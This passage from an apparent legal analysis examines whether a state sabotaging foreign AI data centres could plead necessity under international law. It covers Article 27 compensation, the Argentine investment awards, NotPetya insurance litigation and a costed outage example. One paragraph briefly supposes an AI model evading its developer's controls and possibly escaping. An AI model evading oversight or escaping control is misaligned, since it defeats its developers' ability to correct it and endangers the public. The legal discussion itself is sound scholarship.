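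### Acting on everyone's behalf

The best argument for the acting state is that third states gain from the sabotage too. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a state racing to superintelligence may lose control of the result and endanger everyone, including its allies. If that danger is real, the small country with the broken payment system was also at risk, and the sabotage protected its population even though it lost two weeks of card payments. On this argument, the sabotage did not impair the country's essential interests on balance, so the plea should succeed even with a fixed limit.

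This is a serious argument, and the Commission's decision to let states protect the international community's interests gives it a legal basis. But it covers only one of the two dangers behind MAIM. If the acting state's real fear is a rival's dominance, third states do not obviously share it. Some may be the rival's allies, and others may not care which of two great powers is ahead.

Even if it feared a loss of control, the acting state would have to prove the peril. The Court's requirement of an established peril prevents a state from justifying nearly any sabotage by pointing to a small chance of extinction. If states could weigh interests without that proof, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone alive would count as about eight million expected deaths, which would outweigh almost any outage.

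A state can meet this standard even if experts disagree and some uncertainty about the future remains, which the Commission accepted is unavoidable, as long as the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. Test results showing that a particular model was already evading its developer's controls, and could do serious damage if it escaped, would be much better evidence than a general forecast about superintelligence. But such evidence may arrive late. Acting earlier, while a data centre is still empty, as MIRI proposes, would spare the tenants but leave the acting state with much weaker proof of an imminent danger, and so a weaker plea of necessity.

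The acting state's own conduct may also defeat the plea. If that state has spent years racing to build the same technology, the target can argue that the acting state helped create the emergency, as Hungary did. The contribution has to be substantial, so merely having an AI industry would not be enough. But a government that urged its companies to win the race whatever the consequences would struggle to plead that the race had become too dangerous. A country with no frontier developer would have a better case, though it might be less able to carry out the sabotage.

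### Whether sabotage is the only way

The acting state must also rule out lawful alternatives, including cooperation with other governments, and a valid plea of necessity covers only what was strictly necessary. If the state could have suspended the developer's account, the plea does not cover cutting power to the whole campus. Sabotage would also be hard to justify as necessary if it delayed the project by only a few weeks and the danger then returned, unless the state had a realistic plan for using that time.

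In *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies*, Lahmann (2023) explains that this condition has been hard to meet. Tribunals looking back at a crisis have usually found that the state could have done something else. He reports criticism from Federica Paddeu and Michael Waibel, who think the test works badly for complicated economic crises. Such crises call for several measures at once, so no single measure is ever the only way. Judges also know how events turned out, which the government did not when it acted.

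Lahmann thinks the first criticism matters less in cyberspace, where an incident usually has one source. In his example, malware is about to burst a Norwegian gas pipeline and investigators trace it to a server near Moscow. Destroying the server would probably end the danger. AI development is more like the economic crisis. If four developers are close to the same dangerous capability, stopping one training run leaves the other three running, and the acting state would need to combine sabotage with export controls and diplomacy. A strict court would say that sabotage was not the only way to avert the danger, since it could not do so alone. A more lenient court would ask whether the combined measures were reasonable, but Lahmann finds no sign that states are moving towards such a test, and he doubts that they should.

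He would give some leeway to a state that had prepared properly. It should have an emergency plan that starts with the least intrusive measures, and should normally notify the state where the server is, unless there are strong signs that this would be futile or make matters worse. If it followed the plan, a tribunal should give it the benefit of the doubt, even if it later turns out that a milder measure would have been enough.

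This is reasonable for a pipeline that may burst within hours. Training a large model usually takes weeks or months, which leaves more time to ask the host to suspend the job or to warn the hospital group to move its records. In 1837 British forces destroyed an American ship that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later demanded proof of a necessity that left "no moment for deliberation". The Commission regards that dispute as really about necessity. A government that spent three months planning an operation against a data centre would struggle to meet Webster's standard.

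### Who decides what third states would accept

A third state may look at the same evidence and conclude that the catastrophe is unlikely, or that keeping its hospitals running matters more than slightly reducing a distant risk. Everyone would benefit from preventing a disaster, but the patients who died in the outage would all come from a few countries.

The Court held in the dams case that the acting state is not the sole judge of necessity. Neither is the third state, so its objection does not automatically defeat the plea. But its views are good evidence of its own interests, and asking for them is one of the less harmful options the acting state is supposed to try. If the third state agrees, its consent will usually excuse the act towards it, and the acting state will not need to plead necessity. If it refuses, the acting state can no longer claim very convincingly that it acted for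 that country's benefit. The need for secrecy may justify leaving some governments out, but it is a weak reason to consult none of them.

Sloane raises a more basic objection in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity*. National legal systems can let people choose the lesser of two evils because courts and legislatures keep the defence under control. International law has no reliable equivalent, and a state that pleads necessity may never have to defend the plea before a judge. Sloane also doubts that Article 25 reflects custom, because the Court relied on the Commission's draft in 1997 without examining what states do, and the Commission then relied on the Court.

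That objection was stronger when Sloane wrote in 2012 than it is now. The eight governments in the Cyber Law Toolkit have since accepted that states can plead necessity in cyberspace. This is some evidence of custom, though a small and mostly European group does not represent all states. Their acceptance also leaves open his concern about who would check a claim of necessity. During the drafting of the Articles, Britain warned that the plea would be open to "very serious abuse". A third state would find it especially hard to challenge secret sabotage justified by secret evidence about a rival's AI.

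In an earlier article, *"Hacking Back" by States and the Uneasy Place of Necessity*, Lahmann explored a treaty-based emergency regime for cyberspace as a solution to a similar problem. For AI, a treaty could specify what evidence a state needs before it interferes with a training run, and require the state to warn hospitals and payment operators that use the same machines. Third states could then help set the terms before an emergency, when they still have some influence over whose services go down.

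## Whether a justified act must be paid for: Argentina's crisis and Article 27

The ILC Articles do not settle who bears the loss when a plea of necessity succeeds, though the host state or the bank's home government may have lost a great deal. Most of the debate over this question comes from Argentina's economic crisis, when foreign investors sought compensation for emergency measures that the government called necessary.

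### What Article 27 leaves open

Under Article 27(a), a state must comply with an obligation again as soon as the excuse for breaking it ends. Article 27(b) leaves compensation open with the words "without prejudice", which neither create nor rule out a duty to pay. A state that wants payment after a justified act must therefore find that duty somewhere other than Article 27.

In its commentary, which the United Nations volume reprints, the International Law Commission left it to the states concerned to agree whether one of them should pay and how much.

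A state that owes full reparation for a wrongful act must restore what it can, pay for the remaining financial damage, including provable lost profits, and make amends for injuries such as an affront to sovereignty. "Material loss" is narrower, but the Commission did not define it. Compensation for material loss would presumably cover burnt-out servers but not include an apology. Whether it would cover lost profits is doubtful, because the Commission described the clause as concerned only with "the adjustment of losses", which sounds more like sharing a loss than making one side bear all of it.

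A duty to pay for a justified act needs its own legal source, because states owe reparation only for wrongful acts and a justified act is not wrongful. States do not normally pay for harm they cause lawfully. A country that raises a tariff within its treaty limits owes nothing to the foreign exporter it ruins. Among the exceptions, the Commission mentioned property that a state takes for a public purpose. The taking can be lawful, but a separate rule requires payment, and the state commits a wrong only if it fails to pay.

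One way around the problem is to treat necessity as an excuse in a stricter sense, so that the act stays wrongful but the state escapes some of the consequences. Compensation would then be a reduced form of reparation. But Paddeu, in *Investment Tribunals, the Duty of Compensation in Cases of Necessity*, points out that most states that support the plea think it makes the conduct lawful. It is also hard to explain in principle why an excuse should cancel only some consequences of a wrong.

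### Argentina's emergency measures

In the 1990s Argentine law fixed the peso at one to the dollar, and foreign companies invested in gas and electricity on the understanding that they could calculate their charges in dollars. In January 2002, with the economy collapsing, the government abandoned the fixed rate and converted those charges into pesos at one to one. From March the official rate was between 3 and 3.85 pesos to the dollar, according to the *Decision of the Ad hoc Committee on the Application for Annulment* (2007). At 3.5 pesos, a gas bill once worth $100 brought in about $29.

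Investors sued under their home countries' investment treaties, and Argentina pleaded necessity. It also relied on Article XI of its treaty with the United States, which allows each party to take measures necessary to maintain public order or protect its essential security interests. By 2012, according to a count that ICSID later repeated, eight tribunals had rejected the plea under Article 25 of the ILC Articles. Two had accepted a defence, both under Article XI.

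The plea had failed, so Argentina owed damages anyway, and most of what the tribunals wrote about compensation for justified acts was an aside. These awards are therefore weaker authority than one would expect from their number.

### A duty to pay: CMS

CMS, an American company with a stake in an Argentine gas pipeline business, won $133.2 million from Argentina in 2005 (Kurtz 2007). The tribunal rejected Argentina's plea of necessity and added that Argentina would have had to pay even if the plea had succeeded. Its main reason was that it would be unfair for one party to the treaty, or its companies, to bear the entire cost of protecting the other party's essential interests. The tribunal said this would be contrary to international law and to the principles of most national legal systems.

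The fairness argument has some force, but the tribunal gave little legal support for it. It treated Article 27 as if it required compensation, listed a few old cases without examining them, and cited no national laws. It also relied on Argentina's own expert, who had accepted that an investor might have a claim once the crisis was over. As the tribunal reported it, that answer was about Argentina resuming its obligations, the subject of Article 27(a), and did not show that Argentina had to pay for losses during the crisis.

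An ICSID annulment committee can set an award aside only on narrow grounds, and an ordinary mistake of law is not one of them. In September 2007 the CMS committee corrected the tribunal's reading of Article 27, explaining that the clause does not require anyone to pay, but Argentina still owed the $133.2 million. ICSID records that the committee annulled part of the award on a different ground. *Introductory Note To Decision Of The Ad Hoc Committee On The Application* (Giorgetti, 2007) identifies that ground as the treaty's "umbrella clause", a promise to honour commitments made to investors. Paddeu therefore appears to be mistaken in writing that the committee annulled the award partly because of the tribunal's reading of Article 27.

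The committee also distinguished the treaty's emergency clause, Article XI, from the general plea of necessity. If Article XI applies, the treaty's protections do not cover the emergency measure, so there is no breach to excuse and nothing to compensate. The committee that reviewed the *Sempra* award later agreed, but left open whether a state relying on the general plea must pay.

A state that sabotages shared compute may owe nothing under a treaty with the host state if that treaty contains a similar security clause. But the clause would not remove the state's separate duty under customary law to respect the host's territory.

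### Agreement or a tribunal's decision: Enron and Sempra

In 2007 the *Enron* and *Sempra* tribunals found Article 27(b) too vague to settle the question of compensation. They thought the parties should agree on it and that, if they could not, the tribunal should decide.

The CMS tribunal had already compared this approach with a French case from 1916, in which wartime coal prices made a gas company's contract with the city of Bordeaux ruinous. French administrative law entitled the company to some help and let the courts set a sum if the two sides could not agree. The *Enron* and *Sempra* tribunals identified no equivalent rule in international law. A tribunal with jurisdiction over a dispute can calculate what one side owes only if some law makes that side liable.

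In *Sempra*, Argentina argued that any payment should cover only losses after the emergency. The tribunal replied that Article 27 does not exclude payment for earlier losses, and pointed to agreements that Argentina had reached with gas licensees in 2007. The tribunal read the text correctly, but the agreements are weak evidence because a government may settle with a gas company just to keep the gas flowing. In 2010, ICSID committees annulled the *Sempra* award and the relevant parts of the *Enron* award for other reasons.

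### Payment as a condition of the plea: EDF

The ICSID tribunal in *EDFI et al. v. Argentina* (2012) went further than CMS. Three companies, one of them an arm of the French utility EDF, had brought a claim over an electricity concession in the province of Mendoza. The tribunal found that Argentina had failed to prove three things: that its measures were the only option, that it had not contributed to the crisis, and that it had either restored the earlier position when it could or compensated the investors. The first two were familiar conditions of necessity. On the third, Argentina had not raised electricity tariffs for more than three years, and by then the investors had sold their interests.

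Argentina complained that the tribunal had invented this last requirement. In 2016 an annulment committee disagreed. It found that the requirement reflected "what is inherent in the very concept of necessity", reasoning that a breach is justified only while the emergency lasts.

Paddeu shows why this does not follow. In her example, a state has promised to deliver ten tonnes of rice on the first day of every month. An emergency from 10 February to 15 July makes it miss five deliveries. Necessity applies only during the emergency, so the state must deliver again on 1 August. That duty does not settle who bears the loss from the five missed deliveries. The state promised to deliver rice, with no option to pay instead, so a duty to pay would be a new obligation and would need its own source.

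Making payment a condition of the plea would also be awkward, because sabotage that was lawful in March could become unlawful in September if the acting state had not paid. The state would then owe full reparation instead of compensation for material loss alone. If there is a duty to pay, it makes more sense as a separate debt that does not affect the plea.

The committee's support for the tribunal carries limited weight because its job was to check only whether the tribunal had applied the law of necessity at all, not whether it had applied it correctly. The committee also described the finding on payment as an aside.

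### No payment: LG&E

In 2006 the *LG&E* tribunal held that Argentina had been in a state of necessity from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003, and that the investor had to bear its losses from that period. Argentina remained liable for breaches before and after it.

The tribunal observed that Article 27 does not specify whether a state must pay compensation, and based its answer on Article XI of the treaty. It reasoned that necessity excludes the wrongfulness of an act, so the state is exempt from liability. Paddeu calls this circular, because the question is whether a state must pay even though its act was not wrongful.

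That criticism is a little harsh. If nobody can identify a rule that requires payment, the injured party bears the loss, and a tribunal needs no further rule to reach that result. The better objection is that *LG&E* depended on a treaty clause, so it shows little about what a state would owe under customary law to a country with which it has no such treaty.

A later tribunal, in *Urbaser*, accepted Argentina's plea of necessity. It awarded the investors no damages, mainly because they were largely responsible for the failure of their investment, and it did not discuss whether necessity carries a duty to pay.

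### Taking property and destroying it

The modern awards draw on a handful of much older cases. In most of the older cases where someone was entitled to payment, a government had taken property or contract rights for its own purposes.

In April 1795 the British navy stopped the *Neptune*, an American ship carrying rice from Charleston to Bordeaux, and the British government bought the cargo at the invoice price plus 10%. The owner wanted what the rice would have fetched in Bordeaux. Britain replied, among other things, that it had faced a famine. A claims commission rejected that defence on the facts. Pinkney, one of its five members, added that even real need would not let Britain make neutrals sell on worse terms than they could have got elsewhere. That principle would support a duty to compensate, but only one commissioner endorsed it, and the commission could apply justice and equity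 as well as law.

In 1894, a Nicaraguan general took two tugboats from American banana traders to move his troops. An arbitrator wrote in 1900 that a government may use private property in a wartime emergency but must afterwards pay in full. However, Nicaragua had already stopped denying liability and agreed to pay whatever he thought just. Under a rule called angary, states at war also had to compensate neutral owners for property they used, so the award can be explained without a general duty to pay for acts justified by necessity.

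The Orinoco company, a French business, lost its Venezuelan concession after Colombia claimed much of the land and local people revolted against the company's monopoly. In 1905 the umpire held that the danger to Venezuela outweighed its contract with the company, but that Venezuela owed the company compensation in place of the contract. He could also decide on grounds of equity, and the ordinary rule that states must pay for foreign property they expropriate is enough to explain the result.

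Paddeu finds the case of the Bulgarian minorities' property a more plausible precedent for compensation than the others. In the 1920s Greece put refugees from Turkey into homes belonging to members of its Bulgarian minority. A League of Nations commission thought that moving the refugees out again would be impossible and that paying the owners would be just. But the League had not told the commission whether to decide on legal grounds, and the commission's proposal may have been a political compromise.

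Expropriation has its own rule on payment, and a state cannot use necessity both to justify taking property and to avoid paying for it. A tribunal took roughly this view in 2018, when Bolivia pleaded necessity after taking over a foreign mining project. If a government seized a data centre and ran its own models on the machines, the owners could use the same reasoning to claim payment.

Sabotage is closer to the case of the *Caroline*, an American ship that British forces destroyed in 1837. The United States valued the ship at $5,000. Lord Ashburton, negotiating for Britain, drafted a paragraph accepting that compensation "might perhaps have been admitted" if the ship had belonged to an innocent private owner. He then withdrew it, and Britain paid nothing. The EDF committee cited the correspondence to show that necessity is temporary. The correspondence does support that point, but its strongest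 support for compensating an innocent bank is a tentative sentence that Ashburton withdrew.

### What governments have said

Paddeu found that just over a dozen states, out of nearly 200, had taken any position on compensation after necessity.

| Position | In comments to the Commission | In legal proceedings |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a duty, or that one could arise | Germany, Russia, United Kingdom | Hungary, Slovakia |
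| Did not clearly accept or reject a duty | Austria, Denmark (for the Nordic countries), Netherlands, Poland | Bolivia |
| Rejected a duty | Chile, France | Argentina, Zimbabwe |

Even some of the supportive states had reservations. Slovakia cited fairness and common sense, but worried that states might pay to escape their obligations. Austria did not reject the idea, but wanted more specific wording so that the clause would not undercut the excuses. Argentina's view is unsurprising from a government facing claims from many investors, but it still counts.

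Paddeu concludes that no customary duty exists. She takes into account that emergencies are rare, which gives states few chances to build up a practice, but the views on record are few and conflicting. They include none from the United States or China, so the positions of the two leading AI powers are unclear.

### The case for making the acting state pay

Still, it seems wrong that an innocent country should pay for another state's rescue. If the acting state disables a foreign hospital's servers to save its own electricity grid, the hospital's country is left to pay for the damage. Roberto Ago and James Crawford, the two lawyers who did most to shape the ILC Articles, favoured compensation, as did several other members of the Commission. They stopped short of a firm rule because there was little state practice and the possible cases varied so much.

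Expecting to pay for every tenant's outage would also give the acting state a reason to find a way of stopping one training run without cutting power to the whole campus. The state would still have to meet the conditions for necessity, so Slovakia's worry about states buying their way out of their obligations is not a good reason to reject payment.

National law offers some support for requiring compensation even when an act was justified. In a well-known American case from 1910, a crew kept its ship tied to a dock during a storm, and the ship battered the dock. The court thought the crew had acted sensibly but made the shipowner pay for the damage. German law lets a person damage somebody else's property to prevent a much greater harm, but entitles the owner to compensation. Rules like these could be evidence of a general principle of law, which international tribunals may apply even where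 no customary rule exists.

But those rules concern private people. When a public official destroys property to protect a whole community, American courts have often refused compensation. In 1853 California's Supreme Court held that the official who had a San Francisco house blown up to stop a fire did not have to pay its owner. A state acting to prevent a catastrophe looks more like that official than like the shipowner, at least if it is protecting the public in general. The comparison is imperfect because a foreign bank's customers, unlike the homeowner, may not belong to the community being protected.

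A better argument for payment is that the plea of necessity was itself accepted as custom on evidence that may be thin. Paddeu accepts that few customary rules would survive very close scrutiny, and Sloane doubted whether Article 25 has enough practice behind it. An acting state that pleads necessity but denies a customary duty to pay would be asking a tribunal to be lenient about the evidence for the plea and strict about the evidence for the duty. A tribunal might reasonably refuse. The acting state could answer that the International Court of Justice has endorsed the plea as custom, whereas on payment the Court only recorded Hungary's concession.

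On the evidence so far, Paddeu is probably right that customary law contains no duty to pay. But the tribunals are divided enough that an acting state could not count on avoiding payment.

### When necessity justifies the breach towards a third state

Article 27(b) was written for cases where the acting state breaches a third state's rights under a valid plea of necessity. The third state cannot demand reparation. To be compensated for its material loss, it would need a treaty, an agreement, or a tribunal willing to find a duty to compensate in customary law or general principles.

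Treaties will seldom help those harmed get compensation. The tribunal in *BG Group* thought that Britain's investment treaty with Argentina could require compensation in an emergency, but most such treaties do not address the question. A 1998 treaty between Germany and Brunei requires compensation when a government's forces requisition an investor's property, or destroy it outside combat and without necessity. An investor would get no compensation under that provision for servers that the forces had to destroy, or for losses outside the other party's territory.

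An agreement is more promising, particularly if the third state makes it beforehand. A host state that consents to the suspension of a training run can insist that the acting state pay the other tenants. A treaty on dangerous AI could require the same payment, so that a small country whose hospitals had lost their records would not have to argue about customary law.

Necessity justifies an act only while the danger lasts. Suppose the acting state remotely locks every server on a campus in Malaysia for 20 days, and a tribunal accepts that the lock was necessary at first. If the developer deletes the dangerous model on the fifth day, the acting state owes Malaysia full reparation for the remaining 15 days. Article 27(b) leaves open whether it must also compensate Malaysia for the first five.

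The result could differ if the acting state had wrecked the cooling plant on the first day. The campus might still be out of service for 20 days, but the later losses would be the effects of a single act that was lawful when carried out. The state could then owe less for destroying equipment than for locking it. The limit on what necessity covers should prevent most of this, because a state that could have locked the servers had no need to wreck the plant and would owe full reparation for wrecking it.

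### When only a countermeasure is available

A countermeasure against the target state does not excuse the breach of an obligation owed to Malaysia, so Malaysia is entitled to full reparation and Article 27(b) does not apply.

Malaysia is therefore better off financially when the acting state is retaliating for a hack than when it is preventing a disaster. The acting state has a strong reason to argue necessity towards Malaysia, even if it relies on countermeasures towards the target. Malaysia has an equally strong reason to contest every condition of the necessity plea. If the acting state could have used a milder method, or cannot prove that the danger was imminent, it owes Malaysia full reparation.

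The acting state might offer some money while still insisting that it acted lawfully. A host government that doubts it would win in court, or has no court to go to, may be wise to accept.

### Customers with no right

Article 27(b) does not help a start-up that rented time on the servers, because the acting state usually owed the start-up no duty and so has no breach to excuse. The Commission's commentary discusses only the losses of states "directly affected", so even a tribunal that accepted a duty to pay might not extend that duty to private customers.

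The bank is in a slightly better position if the outage breached its home state's sovereignty, because that government could try to include the bank's losses in its own claim. It is uncertain whether those losses would count as "material loss" to the state, since the Commission did not explain how much the term covers.

Otherwise these customers depend on voluntary payments, which states sometimes make without accepting that they have to. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the United States paid $4.5 million for the dead and injured and described the payment as voluntary. A start-up that lost a week's business would be less likely to persuade a government to pay.

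### Whether the target state can claim its losses

Read literally, Article 27(b) applies to every excuse in its chapter of the ILC Articles, including countermeasures. A target state could therefore argue that it may still be owed compensation even if the countermeasure against it was lawful.

The drafting history, however, suggests that a state taking a valid countermeasure need not compensate its target. The Commission's 1996 draft reserved the question of compensation only for consent, force majeure, distress and necessity, leaving out countermeasures and self-defence. The final version dropped the list, but the commentary gives no sign that the Commission wanted wrongdoers to be compensated. Its stated concern was for innocent third states. The target of a valid countermeasure is itself a wrongdoer, and it can usually end the measure by complying with its own obligations. Compensating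 it for its losses would remove most of the pressure to comply.

If a rival government's hack justifies a proportionate response, the rival's AI developer bears the cost of its interrupted training run. If the response is disproportionate, or continues after the rival has complied, it is no longer a valid countermeasure, and the rival can claim ordinary reparation.

A retailer from the target state that rents servers next to the developer's is a harder case. On the *Archer Daniels Midland* view, a valid countermeasure defeats the retailer's treaty claim. The fairness argument for compensation applies to the retailer as much as to the foreign bank, but the retailer's own government committed the wrong that led to the outage and could have compensated the retailer. Unless a tribunal follows *Corn Products* and treats the treaty right as the retailer's own, the retailer will probably have to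 seek compensation from that government.

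## What customers lose and who pays: NotPetya and a worked example

Customers of a sabotaged data centre bear the cost of the outage first and can only try to recover it later. The best-documented losses of this kind come from NotPetya, a June 2017 cyber attack aimed at Ukraine that also cost companies elsewhere billions of dollars. Insurers eventually covered some of those losses, but Russia, which several governments blamed for the attack, has paid nothing.

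### How the damage left Ukraine

NotPetya looked like ransomware, but its victims could not get their data back by paying. The attackers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, a tax program used by many companies doing business in Ukraine. It then spread by itself through each company's internal network, including offices in other countries. It infected 10,000 machines at the American drug maker Merck within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in all, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2023). An expert for Merck's insurers traced the infection to a server in Merck's Ukraine office, according to *A "Hostile/Warlike" Exclusion in an Insurance Policy Does Not Bar Coverage*.

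Merck put its losses from NotPetya at about $1.4 billion (Carrier Management, 2023), and the Danish shipping company Maersk put its own at up to $300 million. Fortune (2018) describes Maersk's figure as the cost of replacing tens of thousands of computers and servers, but Maersk's reports to investors attributed much of it to lost shipping business. The difference matters because a tribunal will usually accept a bill for a new server more readily than an estimate of lost business.

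Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an estimate by the security company ESET that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. That figure is probably more accurate for infections than for financial losses, since Merck and Maersk alone reported combined losses of about $1.7 billion.

The attackers had good reason to expect foreign victims, even if they had never heard of Merck's Ukraine office, because they chose a program that foreign companies in Ukraine also used and malware that spread without further instructions. A state that cuts a power supply it knows several tenants share is in a similar position.

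### Blame without a claim

Britain publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018, and the United States followed within hours. Australia, Canada, Denmark and several other governments made similar statements. Russia denied it. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" and promised "international consequences", but it named no rule of international law that Russia had broken and did not ask for money. An official declined to say what the consequences would be, according to Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018).

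Governments responded to NotPetya with sanctions and criminal charges, neither of which compensated anyone. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russians whom they linked to military intelligence, according to Security Management's *U.S. Charges Russian Hackers in Most Destructive Cyberattack in History*. No government appears to have sought reparation from Russia for its companies' losses.

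As with Stuxnet, this silence is weak evidence of what governments think the law is. No international court had clear jurisdiction over such a claim, Russia would not have paid voluntarily, and a government bringing one would have had to take a position on which rule a foreign cyber operation breaks. Still, the silence suggests that a company should not rely on its government to recover the cost of an outage, even when it is willing to name the culprit.

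The 2022 hack of the satellite company Viasat ended in much the same way. About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine on 24 February, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a Viasat network that Ukraine's forces used. In Germany, the turbine maker Enercon lost its remote link to about 5,800 wind turbines. The turbines kept generating power automatically, so the German losses were mainly the cost of replacing modems and sending technicians. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia in May, but Germany does not appear to have claimed compensation.

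An international register now records claims against Russia for damage since the day of the Viasat attack, but only if the damage occurred in Ukraine. A Ukrainian customer whose modem failed in the attack might qualify, while a German wind farm that lost the same service would not.

### Merck's dispute with its insurers

Merck's property insurance covered all risks except those its policies specifically excluded. One exclusion was for hostile or warlike action by a government in time of peace or war. The insurers argued that NotPetya was hostile action by Russia. Merck replied that an attack on a drug company's computers was nothing like war.

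A New Jersey trial court agreed with Merck, and an appeal court upheld the ruling in May 2023. The appeal judges held that the war exclusion required some military action, and that a cyber attack on a company outside the conflict did not qualify. By then Merck had settled with many of its insurers. *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn't Apply to NotPetya Attack* (Sams, 2023) put the amount still in dispute with the remaining eight at $699,475,000. Those eight settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could decide the case.

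K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023) calls this the first appellate ruling on whether a war exclusion applies to a state-sponsored cyber attack. The ruling is of limited value to cloud customers because the court interpreted one old clause under the law of one American state, and insurers have since rewritten their policies.

### What insurers now exclude

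In 2020, Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers sell specialist cover, began requiring every policy to state whether it covered cyber losses. This made it harder to claim for a cyber attack, as Merck had, under a property policy that did not clearly address one.

In August 2022 Lloyd's went further by requiring new exclusions in standalone cyber policies. Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Insurers Must Exclude Catastrophic State-Backed Cyber-Attacks* (2022) explains that Lloyd's was concerned a state-backed attack could spread too widely for the market to absorb the losses, even without a war. From 31 March 2023, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson, these policies had to exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. Smaller state-backed attacks could still be covered.

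According to DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024), some Lloyd's insurers complained that the rules put them at a disadvantage against competitors elsewhere, and Lloyd's revised its requirements in May 2024. Insurers now use many versions of the exclusion, according to Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance*, so two tenants in the same data hall may have quite different cover.

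One model clause from the Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body, keeps cover for "bystanding" computers, meaning those outside the state that the attack has seriously impaired. If NotPetya had seriously impaired Ukraine, Merck would still have had cover under this clause for its computers in New Jersey, but not for those in Kyiv. A foreign bank that rents servers on the campus would be in a worse position than Merck if the sabotage seriously impaired the host state, because its rented machines are inside that state, wherever its head office is.

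The more serious the effects of an outage, the stronger the claim by the bank's government that the acting state breached its sovereignty, but the more likely it is that insurers can refuse to pay. Some of the model clauses also give weight to a government's public attribution of the attack, so a government that blames another state to support its claim could help the insurers prove that the exclusion applies.

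Insurers are even less likely to cover losses if the acting state uses a missile or drone. The claims firm Crawford & Company (2026) pointed out, in writing about the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, that commercial property policies probably exclude losses arising directly or indirectly from war.

### The Belgrade settlement

In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people and injuring 27. The United States said it had meant to hit a Yugoslav military procurement office but had used an outdated map. China was a third state harmed by a campaign against Yugoslavia.

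| Payment | Amount | For |
|---|---|---|
| United States to China, agreed in July 1999 | $4.5 million | The dead and injured |
| United States to China, agreed in December 1999 | $28 million | Damage to the embassy |
| China to the United States, agreed in December 1999 | $2.87 million | Damage by protesters to American missions in China |

Dumbaugh's *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade* (2000) explains that American officials called the first payment voluntary to avoid admitting liability. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing* calls both payments compensation. Western diplomats said Washington did not want to set a precedent for compensating damage in military conflicts, according to The Irish Times' *US to pay $28m compensation to China for bombing embassy*.

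Dumbaugh's breakdown of the $28 million helps in valuing an outage. The sum reflected the cost of a comparable embassy and included temporary housing for staff and replacement of furniture and technical equipment. Temporary housing is roughly equivalent to the substitute servers a tenant rents while its own are down.

China had several advantages that a cloud tenant lacks. The United States admitted bombing the embassy, the building belonged to a state, and international law specifically protects embassies. China had also suspended talks with the United States on military contacts, arms proliferation and human rights, which gave Washington a reason to settle. A small country whose companies lost their servers would have much less to bargain with.

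### Which losses count as direct

The largest body of decisions on foreign companies' losses from one state's unlawful act comes from the UN Compensation Commission, which handled claims over Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and accepted only "direct" losses. In *Compensation for Business Losses Resulting from Iraq's Unlawful Invasion and Occupation* (1992), its governing council said a company had to describe in detail how the invasion caused its particular loss, and could not simply blame the economic chaos that followed. Iraq owed the full amount even if the UN trade embargo would also have been enough to cause the loss, but owed nothing if the embargo was the only cause.

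In 1999, a UN Compensation Commission panel on transport claims listed the places and dates for which companies could normally recover. Bahrain was on the list only from 22 February 1991, when an Iraqi missile struck, until the ceasefire on 2 March. The panel left out the United Arab Emirates because the country was beyond the range of Iraq's missiles. A similar commission for the 2026 war would presumably list both countries.

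Companies with a branch or agency inside the listed area could claim for a general fall in business there. Those without one had to prove that they dealt regularly with the same customer, on terms that were easy to establish, and made consistent profits from those dealings. A bank with its own servers and technicians on the campus might count as present, but a start-up on another continent that rents chips there probably would not, and would have to meet the stricter standard.

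The panel also allowed claims for the extra insurance that ships and aircraft needed to enter the danger area. Insurers had raised their prices independently, but the increase was a foreseeable result of the invasion. The panel refused claims for more expensive fuel, because oil prices had risen worldwide through market forces. By the same reasoning, a cloud tenant that loses its chips and rents others could claim the extra cost, but a company elsewhere could not claim merely because the attack made chips scarcer and raised its rent.

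The insurance ruling may also help tenants who lose their machines because the target state seizes the surviving compute. On the panel's approach, a reasonably foreseeable seizure would not break the causal link between the sabotage and their loss.

Lost profit was harder to recover than lost property. The UN Compensation Commission's governing council required "reasonable certainty" and preferred past results to forecasts (*Propositions and Conclusions on Compensation for Business Losses*, 1992). One contractor had lost money in Iraq and could no longer afford the guarantee needed to bid on a project in Sri Lanka, so it claimed the profit it would have made there. A panel of the Commission (1998) refused the claim because the loss came from the contractor's financial difficulties, not from the invasion itself. Many AI start-ups have never made a profit, so they would struggle to prove that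 they lost profit because of an outage.

Claimants also had to limit their losses where they reasonably could. The 1998 panel did not expect contractors to remove heavy construction equipment from Iraq while their staff were fleeing, but it let one company recover the cost of covering its machines with tarpaulins and protective coatings. Cloud tenants can move their work much more easily than contractors can move heavy equipment, so a tribunal would probably expect more of them. It should still make allowances for a tenant whose national law forbids it to move data abroad.

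These rulings are persuasive but not binding outside the Kuwait claims. However, the ordinary rules on reparation also cover lost profits only as far as the claimant can prove them, and exclude damage that is too remote.

### A hypothetical outage

In a hypothetical example, a site has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The target state's AI developer uses 60,000 of them, and companies from one third state rent the other 40,000. Sabotage destroys some of the storage and takes the whole site offline for 30 days, or 720 hours. The tenants have paid in advance, and their contracts give them no refund.

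EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives the rental price in actual deals in mid-October. At that price, the tenants paid $78.9 million (40,000 chips × $2.74 × 720 hours) for chips they could not use.

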